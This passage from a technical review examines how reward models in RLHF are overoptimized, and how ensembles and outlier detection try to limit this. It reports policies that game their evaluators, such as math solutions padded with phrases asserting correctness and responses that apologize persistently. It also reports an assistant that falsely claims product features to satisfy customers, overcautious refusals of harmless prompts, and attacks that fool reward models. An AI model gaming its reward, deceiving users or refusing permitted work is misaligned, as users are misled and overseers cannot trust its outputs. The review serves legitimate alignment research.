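DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, has the mildest bias against hedging of the five models here, so its penalty for hedging must depend heavily on the type of question. The newer models' penalty depends much less than it should on whether they can answer the question. On math questions that Skywork-Llama-8B got wrong, it still preferred the direct version of the correct answer every time. AllenAI's model is an exception on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers. There, it usually favored the hedged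 version when the answer was wrong.

Fein and colleagues did not examine the labels used to train these models or ask people to judge the same pairs, so their results cannot show whether the newer models exaggerate their raters' preferences or copy them.

### Stated confidence

A model can also express confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They tested two publicly released models, one tuned with PPO and the other with DPO, before and after preference tuning. On common-sense questions, the ratings were spread out before tuning and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

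The team then tested reward models by adding a random confidence score to existing responses. Given two copies of a response, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had rejected the response.

Preference datasets generally lack such scores, so these reward models were probably trained on few of them and had to extrapolate. Their errors went in the same direction, so they were not random. The models may have extended a learned preference for confident wording to the scores, or the errors may come from an association already present in the language models they were built on. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

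Leng and colleagues' training runs show when this error reaches the policy. Their measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\big|$$

A model's average confidence is at most its accuracy plus this error, and equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. The table averages results for Llama 3 8B over six datasets, with the model answering directly rather than reasoning step by step first.

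| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 42.6% | 94.1% |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 41.1% | 95.2% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 45.9% | 99.7% |
| Same, with corrected reward model | 54.4% | 37.5% | 91.9% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but this model's calibration error fell on four of the six datasets. Its accuracy rose, and its stated confidence probably changed little. Stated confidence also did not change in a GRPO run in *Reward Bias Substitution* until the researchers added a length penalty.

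The large change came when the team added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The policy then appears to have given nearly maximum confidence scores on everything, and its scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The covariance rule predicts this, because the reward model's bias can affect the policy only once confidence scores appear in the training responses.

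For the last row, the team kept the same prompts but trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence scores on preferred responses and low ones on rejected responses. The policy's confidence then fell, so the reward model must have caused much of the earlier rise. Labels covering the missing cases were enough to correct the reward model, which supports the sparse-data explanation for this feature.

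### Overconfidence without biased raters

Models also become overconfident when no rater has judged their wording. The evidence for this comes from the probability a model assigns to its answer, or from its ability to recognize its own errors.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical data using supervised training, GRPO and DPO. Supervised training gave well-calibrated probabilities, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. For DPO, the preferred answers were the correct labels and the rejected ones were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for math and trivia, empty strings, so a rater's dislike of hedging could not have influenced the preference data.

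In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The paper suggests that DPO may have reduced the variety of the model's outputs, or that training on answers marked as correct may have taught the model to expect its own answers to be correct. The paper did not test these explanations separately.

The optimal-policy formula shows how optimization can do this by itself. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 60% of the time, and such answers are right 60% of the time. A reward model scores that answer 1 point above the alternative, whether or not it is right. At $1/\beta = 2$, the odds of giving that answer rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the model gives it 92% of the time. The answer is still right only 60% of the time, so the policy's probabilities no longer match its accuracy, even though the reward model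 neither rewards nor penalizes hedging.

Preference tuning isn't the only stage that increases overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors through the training of the public Tülu 3 model family, using answers about three tokens long. Supervised training alone increased them from 63 to 258. In Mistral and Llama models, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers increased them further, by up to 13.7 times. A model's probabilities can shift without changing its wording, so these results don't explain why phrases such as "I think" disappear. But they do show that correcting the raters' bias would leave some overconfidence.

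### Caveats and refusals

Early work at Anthropic produced the opposite drift. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained an assistant on two kinds of preference data. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses in one set of conversations and the more harmless in another, where their task was to write prompts likely to provoke a harmful response.

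Refusals do well in that second comparison. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the assistant became evasive and attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies. If so, the problem was already in the labels, which left out the value of a useful reply. The crowdworkers had not necessarily made a mistake, because they were asked about harmlessness and evasive replies are harmless.

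Refusing an innocent question is a different problem, because the refusal is wrong even by the standard of harmlessness. A reward model might learn from hostile prompts to score refusals highly in general, or a policy might generalize refusal to prompts where the reward does not favor it. Anthropic's account of the evasive assistant does not distinguish between these possibilities.

*Constitutional AI* replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgments from an AI model that followed written principles. With too much training, the resulting policy still drifted toward formulaic caution, adding stock reassurances to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

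Raters who judge overall quality, by contrast, penalize refusals. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers rate responses from 1 to 5 and another group mark ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other error, and much more than a factual mistake did. Whether training makes refusals more common should therefore depend on how the developer weights each kind of judgment, as with the two reward signals in the GPT-4o update.

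Penalizing refusals could also remove honest expressions of uncertainty. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to sound cautious and uncertain, the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. If the two behaviors also occur together in the reference policy's responses, a reward model that penalizes only refusals will make expressions of doubt rarer too, though none of these studies tested this.

In a 2026 experiment summarized in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Srivastava and colleagues trained a reward model to ignore irrelevant features and used it for best-of-N sampling. The selected responses refused harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected by an ordinary reward model. The difference is small, and the experiment compares two reward models rather than a policy before and after training.

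### Vague wording

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured stated uncertainty and vague wording in the same models. In their simulated shop, a customer wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but can see only prices and has to ask an assistant about everything else. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left this information out. The table shows what a Llama 3 8B assistant claimed before and after RLHF.

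| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature | Left it uncertain | Denied the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

After RLHF, the assistant rarely left the matter uncertain, even when it had no information. Yet its use of "weasel words" rose by 26.8%. The paper defines these as vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." A simple count of hedging words would include this sentence as an expression of uncertainty because it contains "may" and "some", but the customer can't learn from it what the assistant does or doesn't know.

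Weasel words also became more common outside the shop setting, by 9.9% in a set of scenarios with 100 different assistant roles and by 9.8% on political questions. The OpenAI model that labelled the responses agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the category. But the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

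Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims depended much less on those beliefs. The researchers conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than worse at recognizing it.

The false claims probably come from the feedback used in training. The models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier project by several of the same researchers, where they were rewarded for immediate user satisfaction. A customer who is falsely told that the cheapest phone has 5G is satisfied until the phone arrives without it. When *RLHS* showed evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave feedback, the trained assistants served users better and satisfaction stayed high.

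The source of the vague wording is harder to identify because neither project compared the rewards for vague and plain versions of the same answer. Evaluators may have liked the vagueness, or it may have spread because it often accompanied the cheerful claims they liked. Reward learning could also have contributed, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that other reward models favor vague answers more than people do.

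## Do separately trained reward models make the same errors?

When a reward model overvalues vague wording or high stated confidence, it is hard to tell whether it learned this from the labels or whether the labels just failed to correct it. Researchers can get some evidence by retraining the model on the same preference data with a different random seed and checking whether it makes the same errors.

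The seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training data. Neither should matter much where labelled pairs are plentiful. If thousands of pairs led one model to overvalue bulleted answers, a second model trained with a different seed should overvalue them too. But the two may well disagree about the mock laboratory report on red wine, because few labelled pairs resemble it. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of such models should therefore reduce errors from sparse data but leave systematic bias in place.

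### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble can and cannot remove. In the simplest version, the score from reward model $j$ is the response's true quality $u$, plus an error $c$ that all the models share, plus an error $d_j$ of its own:

$$\hat r_j(x,y) = u(x,y) + c(x,y) + d_j(x,y)$$

If the errors are independent of one another, averaging $J$ models gives

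$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the $J$ scores for one response. If both kinds of error have a variance of 1, five models reduce the total from 2 to 1.2, and no number of extra models can bring it below 1.

An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble does not affect how much their scores disagree. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can detect it, because every score would be the same if the true quality of some responses were higher and the shared error lower by the same amount. Detecting a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble.

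Disagreement between separately trained reward models is more informative than agreement. If the models disagree about a response, the labels did not determine its score, as the sparse-data explanation predicts. If they agree, they may have learned the same thing from the labels, or they may have filled a gap in the labels in the same way.

An ensemble also needs a rule for turning several scores into one reward. The mean is the simplest. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats these rules as versions of a single formula, which for equally weighted models can be written as

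$$r_\tau = -\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} e^{-\hat r_j/\tau}\Big)$$

A very large $\tau$ gives the mean of the models' scores, and a $\tau$ near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus $\text{variance}/(2\tau)$. If every model scores a response at 5, the formula gives 5 for any $\tau$, so lowering $\tau$ to be more cautious cannot correct an error that all the models share.

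### Ensembles with simulated labels

In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model and checked whether they disagreed most where they were most wrong. The results were discouraging, with a rank correlation between disagreement and error of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they shared the same pretraining.

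Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) had much more success in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In their simulation, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced people, both to label the training pairs and to score the final answers. They used its labels on pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts to train five reward models, which had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

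In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, choosing answers with an ensemble gave final gold scores about 30% higher than choosing with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. These percentages depend on where the reward scale's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the ensembles' answers beat the single models' answers on about 58% of prompts. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization in that setting, but taking the lowest score or penalizing the variance prevented any visible decline in the gold score.

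Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.01$). A single reward model needed $\beta = 0.2$, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

The reward models' disagreement changed as expected under the sparse-data explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimized their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Without the penalty, the policy apparently moved toward responses that only some of the models scored highly.

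Performance on held-out data did not predict which reward models would fail. In the best-of-N runs with clean labels, the reward model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. This is an example of underspecification, in which reward models that perform about equally well on held-out preference data score other responses differently.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

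Coste and colleagues' reward models all started from the same pretrained model, so their experiment could not show how much pretraining matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of web text they were trained on. For each task, the team then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models of each size.

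Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies in Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The third rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with the articles.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points on the two preference tasks. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose the same one only 39% to 45% of the time. Two models from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 6%.

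Reward models can choose different responses without seriously disagreeing, since the best two of 16 responses may have nearly equal scores. Each model also scored the others' choices, which gives a better idea of how much they disagree. At the largest N, the score from a model with different pretraining rose 74% to 81% as much as the score from the model that made the choice, compared with 89% to 94% for a model with the same pretraining. So about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to one pretraining. The rest was either real improvement or an error common to all the models, and we can't tell which from their scores.

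Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. The team sampled five summaries per post at intervals during training and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs from different pretraining runs. If training makes a policy's five summaries more alike, that may explain part of the fall, because small errors affect the ranking more when the true differences are small.

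Ensembles helped, and they usually helped most when their members came from different pretraining runs. The table shows how a larger T5 reward model scored dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models. Each ensemble uses the mean of its members' scores.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
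| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the single reward model's score fell first and the pretraining ensemble's fell last. Larger reward models failed less. With 3 billion parameters and $\beta = 0.025$, even the single model's policy scored 2.32, compared with 2.55 for the pretraining ensemble. Cautious rules for combining the ensemble's scores, such as subtracting the standard deviation, made little difference, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

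The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to check, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on these data, showed more overoptimization in the same policies.

### Five changes that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' answers differed sharply from both the reference policy's answers and the labelled ones. They found five such differences, and averaging five separately pretrained reward models did not prevent any of them.

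In the dialogues, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. Only about 8% of the labelled answers contained one, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. On the Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest string of characters copied from the post also doubled in length. In the training data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, with only slightly more copying. The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

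The changes to the news summaries are a special case because the reward models may not have been wrong. They had learned from labelled examples to judge whether one text follows from another, and a summary that leaves out numbers avoids errors in them. The reward did not measure how informative a summary was. Changing the seed would not fix that, and ensembles brought only small gains on this task.

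Longer summaries and more copying are easier to trace to the labels, which slightly favored both. Every reward model could learn these preferences, so it is not surprising that all the policies moved in the same direction. By the covariance rule, optimization can turn a small preference into a large drift, even when the preference is accurate.

Lists are harder to explain, because raters had shown no overall preference for them. All the policies started from the same reference policy. If its answers with lists also tended to have something the reward models scored highly, such as more detail, lists would spread in every run. The labels could also contain a preference for lists that doesn't show in the totals, and a few labels may be enough, since Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to favor lists by adding only about 100 pairs. Or the preference could come from pretraining, since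 all five models had the same architecture and learned from samples of the same web text.

The seed still had some effect on lists, since they reached 50% with only three of the five reward models. Averaging the scores lets a majority of the models outweigh the rest. Using the lowest score instead might have limited lists if the other two models scored them low, but the comparison of these changes used only the mean.

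### Agreement far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues think the policy moves to regions where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner." They cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data.

Separately trained reward models can make the same error when they learn from the same labels. Suppose raters compared summaries of up to 40 words, and within that range every 10 extra words added 1 point of quality. Five reward models trained on these labels learn slightly different slopes, between 0.95 and 1.05 points per 10 words. The policy then writes an 80-word summary whose second half adds nothing. Its true quality is 4, but the reward models score it between 7.6 and 8.4. The scores differ by at most 0.8, but all of them are too high by about 4.

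Neither explanation fits this result in its simple form. The error occurs on unfamiliar responses, as the sparse-data explanation predicts, but it hardly varies with the seed, which contradicts that explanation. Systematic bias would explain why every model makes the same error, but it should affect familiar responses, and here the scores are accurate for those, which are summaries of up to 40 words. More labels on long summaries would fix the problem, but more reward models would not.

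Extrapolation is a plausible explanation for the Reddit summaries, since few labelled summaries were twice the average length. It is a weaker explanation for lists. The reward models were trained on roughly 22,000 pairs of dialogue answers, and 8% of those answers, about 3,500, were lists. A policy that uses lists half the time differs greatly from the training data as a whole, but each of its answers could still resemble many labelled ones. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how common each feature became, not how much reward each model gave for it, so their results don't show whether the cause was extrapolation or a bias that was present from the start.

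### Why the two experiments reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles with a small KL penalty prevent overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles beat single reward models in both experiments, so the measurements conflict less than the conclusions suggest.

The experiments differ mainly in the errors they could contain. In the simulation, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined quality. If it overvalued lists, a policy that wrote more of them would count as having improved. The label noise was random, so it did not consistently favor any feature. Small reward models fitted to such labels will make many errors that depend on the seed, which an ensemble is good at removing. The reward models in the simulation could still share extrapolation errors, but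 they could not learn a shared mistake from the labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, checked the results with a judge that was not trained on those preferences, and looked for specific features in the answers. They trained each policy roughly to convergence at several KL weights, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during training.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also reports that an ensemble reduced overoptimisation in a simulation with a gold model. The ensemble used three scoring layers on one shared network, which takes much less compute than three full reward models. This result is further evidence that ensembles remove seed-dependent errors, but the simulation has the same limitation.

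### More varied ensembles

If reward models make the same errors because they are too similar, building them on different language models should help more than changing the seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. It tested ten leading reward models, built on either Llama or Gemma, by having them score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained in reward models trained for the study on identical preference data. An ensemble that mixed the two families could cancel part of this difference.

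In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, rewarding it according to how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. The model first served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose above 90%, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. By then, the solutions were full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." Mixing evaluators from different model families did not prevent collapse.

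The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities of "Yes" from four evaluators in different model families. This rule is fairly cautious, because one evaluator that is nearly certain of "No" can sharply lower the average. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed. These evaluators were language models answering a question, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the policy itself. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, which is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, since those answers came from outside the evaluators' own judgments.

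Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information a panel of reward models contains. If the errors of $J$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Their panel of four was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true value is probably somewhat higher. They measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

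In a second test, five models scored 32 solutions to each of 120 math problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one solution was correct. Selecting by the models' mean score gave a correct solution for 12 problems, and the best of the more elaborate rules gave one for 13.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested when disagreement between reward models predicts low quality. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model. On the reference policy's ordinary responses, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). They then trained a policy to find responses that one model scored highly and the other scored low. On those responses, the correlation was −0.70, although the search method itself produces some of that correlation. A penalty for disagreement may therefore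 add little but noise at first, and become useful only if the policy starts producing responses like the ones this search found.

Attacks have found bad responses that even leading reward models score highly. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the reward model. The attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron reward models, so an ensemble of both should resist them.

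Ordinary optimization found far fewer successful attacks. When the team ran reinforcement learning for three times as many steps as gave the best result, human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the answers as successful attacks. In the simulated version, the overoptimized answers were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. This suggests that severe, model-specific errors exist, but that a typical run spends much of its time exploiting milder ones. The severe errors still matter later in training. After the team added about 1,000 attacks to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, policies could train two to three times as long before quality declined.

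Other recent methods estimate uncertainty without a full ensemble. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has one model predict a range of rewards for each response, and subtracts a penalty when the reward is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) weights each response in GRPO according to its uncertainty, and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. It calibrates its uncertainty estimates with conformal prediction. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction covers only new cases that resemble the calibration data, and a drifting policy may stop producing such cases.

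*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the best one depends on the dataset and on the model's size and starting point. Gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. It does not test whether better estimates on held-out pairs lead to less reward hacking in training.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that a penalty in best-of-N sampling needs an uncertainty estimate that is small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. Disagreement among reward models does not meet this condition when all the models extrapolate alike, so Eisenstein and colleagues called for methods that directly measure distance from the labelled data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* takes a related approach by penalizing responses whose internal representation in the reward model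 lies far from those of the reference policy's responses. This could catch the 80-word summary on which five reward models agree. It would also penalize a good answer of an unfamiliar kind, and it would do little about an overvalued list if the reference policy often writes similar ones.

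## Are the exploited responses unusual to the reward model?

If optimization exploits gaps in the preference data, the responses it favors should be unlike the ones raters compared. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is only an indirect sign of this, and it misses unusual responses when all the models extrapolate the same way. Researchers have also tried to measure unusualness more directly, using a response's probability under the reference policy, its position in a reward model's internal representation, or the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses.

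### What each measure misses

Probability under the reference policy is easy to compute, and the KL penalty already uses it. But it depends heavily on length. If each token adds about −1 nat to the log-probability, a 300-token answer scores about −300 and a 600-token answer about −600, even if both are equally ordinary. Dividing by length removes this effect, but a badly repetitive answer can then look typical, because once a text starts to repeat itself, each further repetition is easy to predict. The measure also isn't based on the labelled responses, which may have come from other models.

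A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers before it computes a score, and responses that it treats as similar get similar lists. The distance between two lists leaves out differences in wording that don't affect the score, but it can also leave out differences that matter to people. If the model represents a true claim and a confident false one almost identically, the false one will not look unusual, even if the raters saw few claims like it.

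Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses requires true labels, which are expensive when people have to supply them. Accuracy measures the harm directly but does not identify the cause. Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers, which make up 5% of the reference policy's responses and 50% of the optimized policy's. Its accuracy will be lower on the optimized policy's responses even if its training data contained thousands of padded answers. Accuracy can also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike, which makes the better one harder to pick out.

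### Outliers in a compressed representation

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports the most extensive evidence that exploited responses are unusual. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. Training minimizes the usual preference loss plus a charge for the information in the vectors:

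$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda \sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The second term pulls every vector toward the same standard normal distribution. The model therefore keeps only the differences between responses that help enough in predicting the raters' choices. The researchers intend this to remove irrelevant features such as length, but a feature that predicts the labels well can remain even if people would not endorse it.

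They measure how far a response lies from the reference policy's responses with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the reference policy's responses. Unlike straight-line distance, it takes account of which features usually occur together. Suppose the vector held just two numbers, the length of an answer and the amount of information in it, each in standard deviations from the average and with a correlation of 0.9 between them:

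| Answer | Length | Information | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and informative | +2 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Long but says little | +2 | −2 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| Extremely long and informative | +5 | +5 | 7.1 | 5.1 |

If the vectors are normally distributed, only 1% of the reference policy's responses lie beyond a Mahalanobis distance of 3.0. The padded answer is a clear outlier, although neither its length nor its content would be unusual on its own.

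Policies trained with PPO from four language models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) responded to prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless question out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. For every combination of model and dataset, the hacked responses lay far from the reference policy's responses in InfoRM's representation, while the trained policy's other responses overlapped with the reference policy's.

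When the team optimized against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training when the share rose gave a better Llama 2 policy than using a KL penalty did. Penalizing the distance itself during training also worked well. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalized Llama 2 policy's answers 57% of the time and a KL-penalized policy's answers 13% of the time, with the rest tied. On the harmlessness prompts, the lead was much smaller, 30% to 24%. The helpfulness result suggests that a KL penalty blocks many changes in wording that do no harm.

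The evidence for the separation is a set of plots, which don't show what share of hacked responses the test would catch or how often it would flag a good one. Before computing the share of outliers, the team also discarded reference responses far from the average and remapped the vectors to make hacked responses stand out. Both steps can exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

A bigger problem is that the separation depends on InfoRM. In an ordinary reward model's representation, the outliers were scattered and many were not hacked responses. Yet policies trained against an ordinary reward model showed the most severe hacking. The hacked responses were unusual in the representation of a second reward model, used as a detector, but the comparison gives little sign that they were unusual in the representation of the model the policies were trained against.

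The distances also start from the reference policy's responses, not from the labelled ones. The paper offers a proof that connects the two. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top h$, and that the labels determine the weights only up to a margin $B$. The lowest reward consistent with the labels is then

$$\hat\theta^\top h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

so, with features measured from their average, subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance amounts to scoring each response as cautiously as the data require. But this step needs the labelled responses to come from the reference policy. In the experiments, the reference policy had learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, while the labelled dialogues came from Anthropic's assistants. A large distance therefore shows that a response is unlike the reference policy's, and only suggests that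 raters had seen little like it.

### Missing data or an extreme value?

Even if a response is an outlier relative to the labelled data, it need not reflect an error caused by missing data. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about weird Christmas traditions. The policy describes the Krampus, Christmas Eve dinner and gingerbread houses, then adds a long paragraph of good wishes, several of them repeated. Raters must have compared many answers that ended with a friendly line, but probably very few that ended with a paragraph like this.

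Suppose the reward model gives slightly too much credit for a single friendly line, and the policy adds nine more. The resulting response is far from the training data, but the reward model already made the same mistake on familiar responses. Alternatively, the reward model may score one friendly line correctly and overrate only the later ones, which would be an extrapolation error. The response's Mahalanobis distance from the training data is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell the two errors apart.

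One could tell them apart by removing the good wishes one at a time and comparing the reward model's preferences with people's at each step. The outlier experiments did not do this. For length, Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve comes closest to such a test, although it covers only the reward model's preferences. The curve was steepest for short answers, so the reward model did not reward length only in unusually long answers.

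GPT-4's criteria for hacking also limit what the experiment can show. A flattering, overconfident or needlessly bulleted answer that stays on topic meets none of them, so GPT-4 would usually have marked it as normal. The responses marked as normal overlapped with the reference policy's in InfoRM's representation, so these milder forms of exploitation may not be unusual there.

### A reward model that favored apologies

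Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, examined the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts each next token. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted a policy's responses by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each response and compared these averages. The mean similarity was 0.67 between hacked responses, 0.75 between normal ones, and 0.45 between a hacked response and a normal one.

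The two groups differ, but this doesn't show that the hacked group is unusual to the reward model. Neither group was compared with the responses used to train the reward model, and the hidden states come from the policy, so they don't show how the reward model represents either group. Because the researchers sorted the responses by reading them, the groups were bound to differ in some visible way. Any consistent difference, such as whether the response apologizes, could lower the similarity between the groups.

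Apologies are the paper's example of how overoptimization begins. During its own training, a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing an apology. The policy then apologized persistently and received inflated rewards, until reinforcement learning collapsed.

Huang and colleagues don't report how common apologies were in the preference data. But assistants often apologize, especially when they refuse a request, so the reward model had probably seen many examples. If so, the mistake started as a systematic bias. A policy that apologizes in every answer would later look like an outlier by most measures, but only because the bias had already led it to produce unusual responses. A detector applied at the end of training could not show which came first.

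Huang and colleagues feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model and retrain a small part of that model throughout reinforcement learning to correct such errors. With a Llama 3 policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, was 38.2%, compared with 30.2% under the unmodified reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information.

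However, the method labels the new training pairs without human input, treating the response with the highest reward in each group as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. If apologetic responses already score highest, this would reinforce the preference for apologies unless information in the hidden states changed the scores.

### A judge that stayed accurate

A policy can also change without making its judge unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter language model to build a judge that estimates the probability that an answer to a math problem is correct, without seeing the answer key. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO for 100 steps, using the judge's probability as the reward, and checked all 25,600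 of its training answers against the key.

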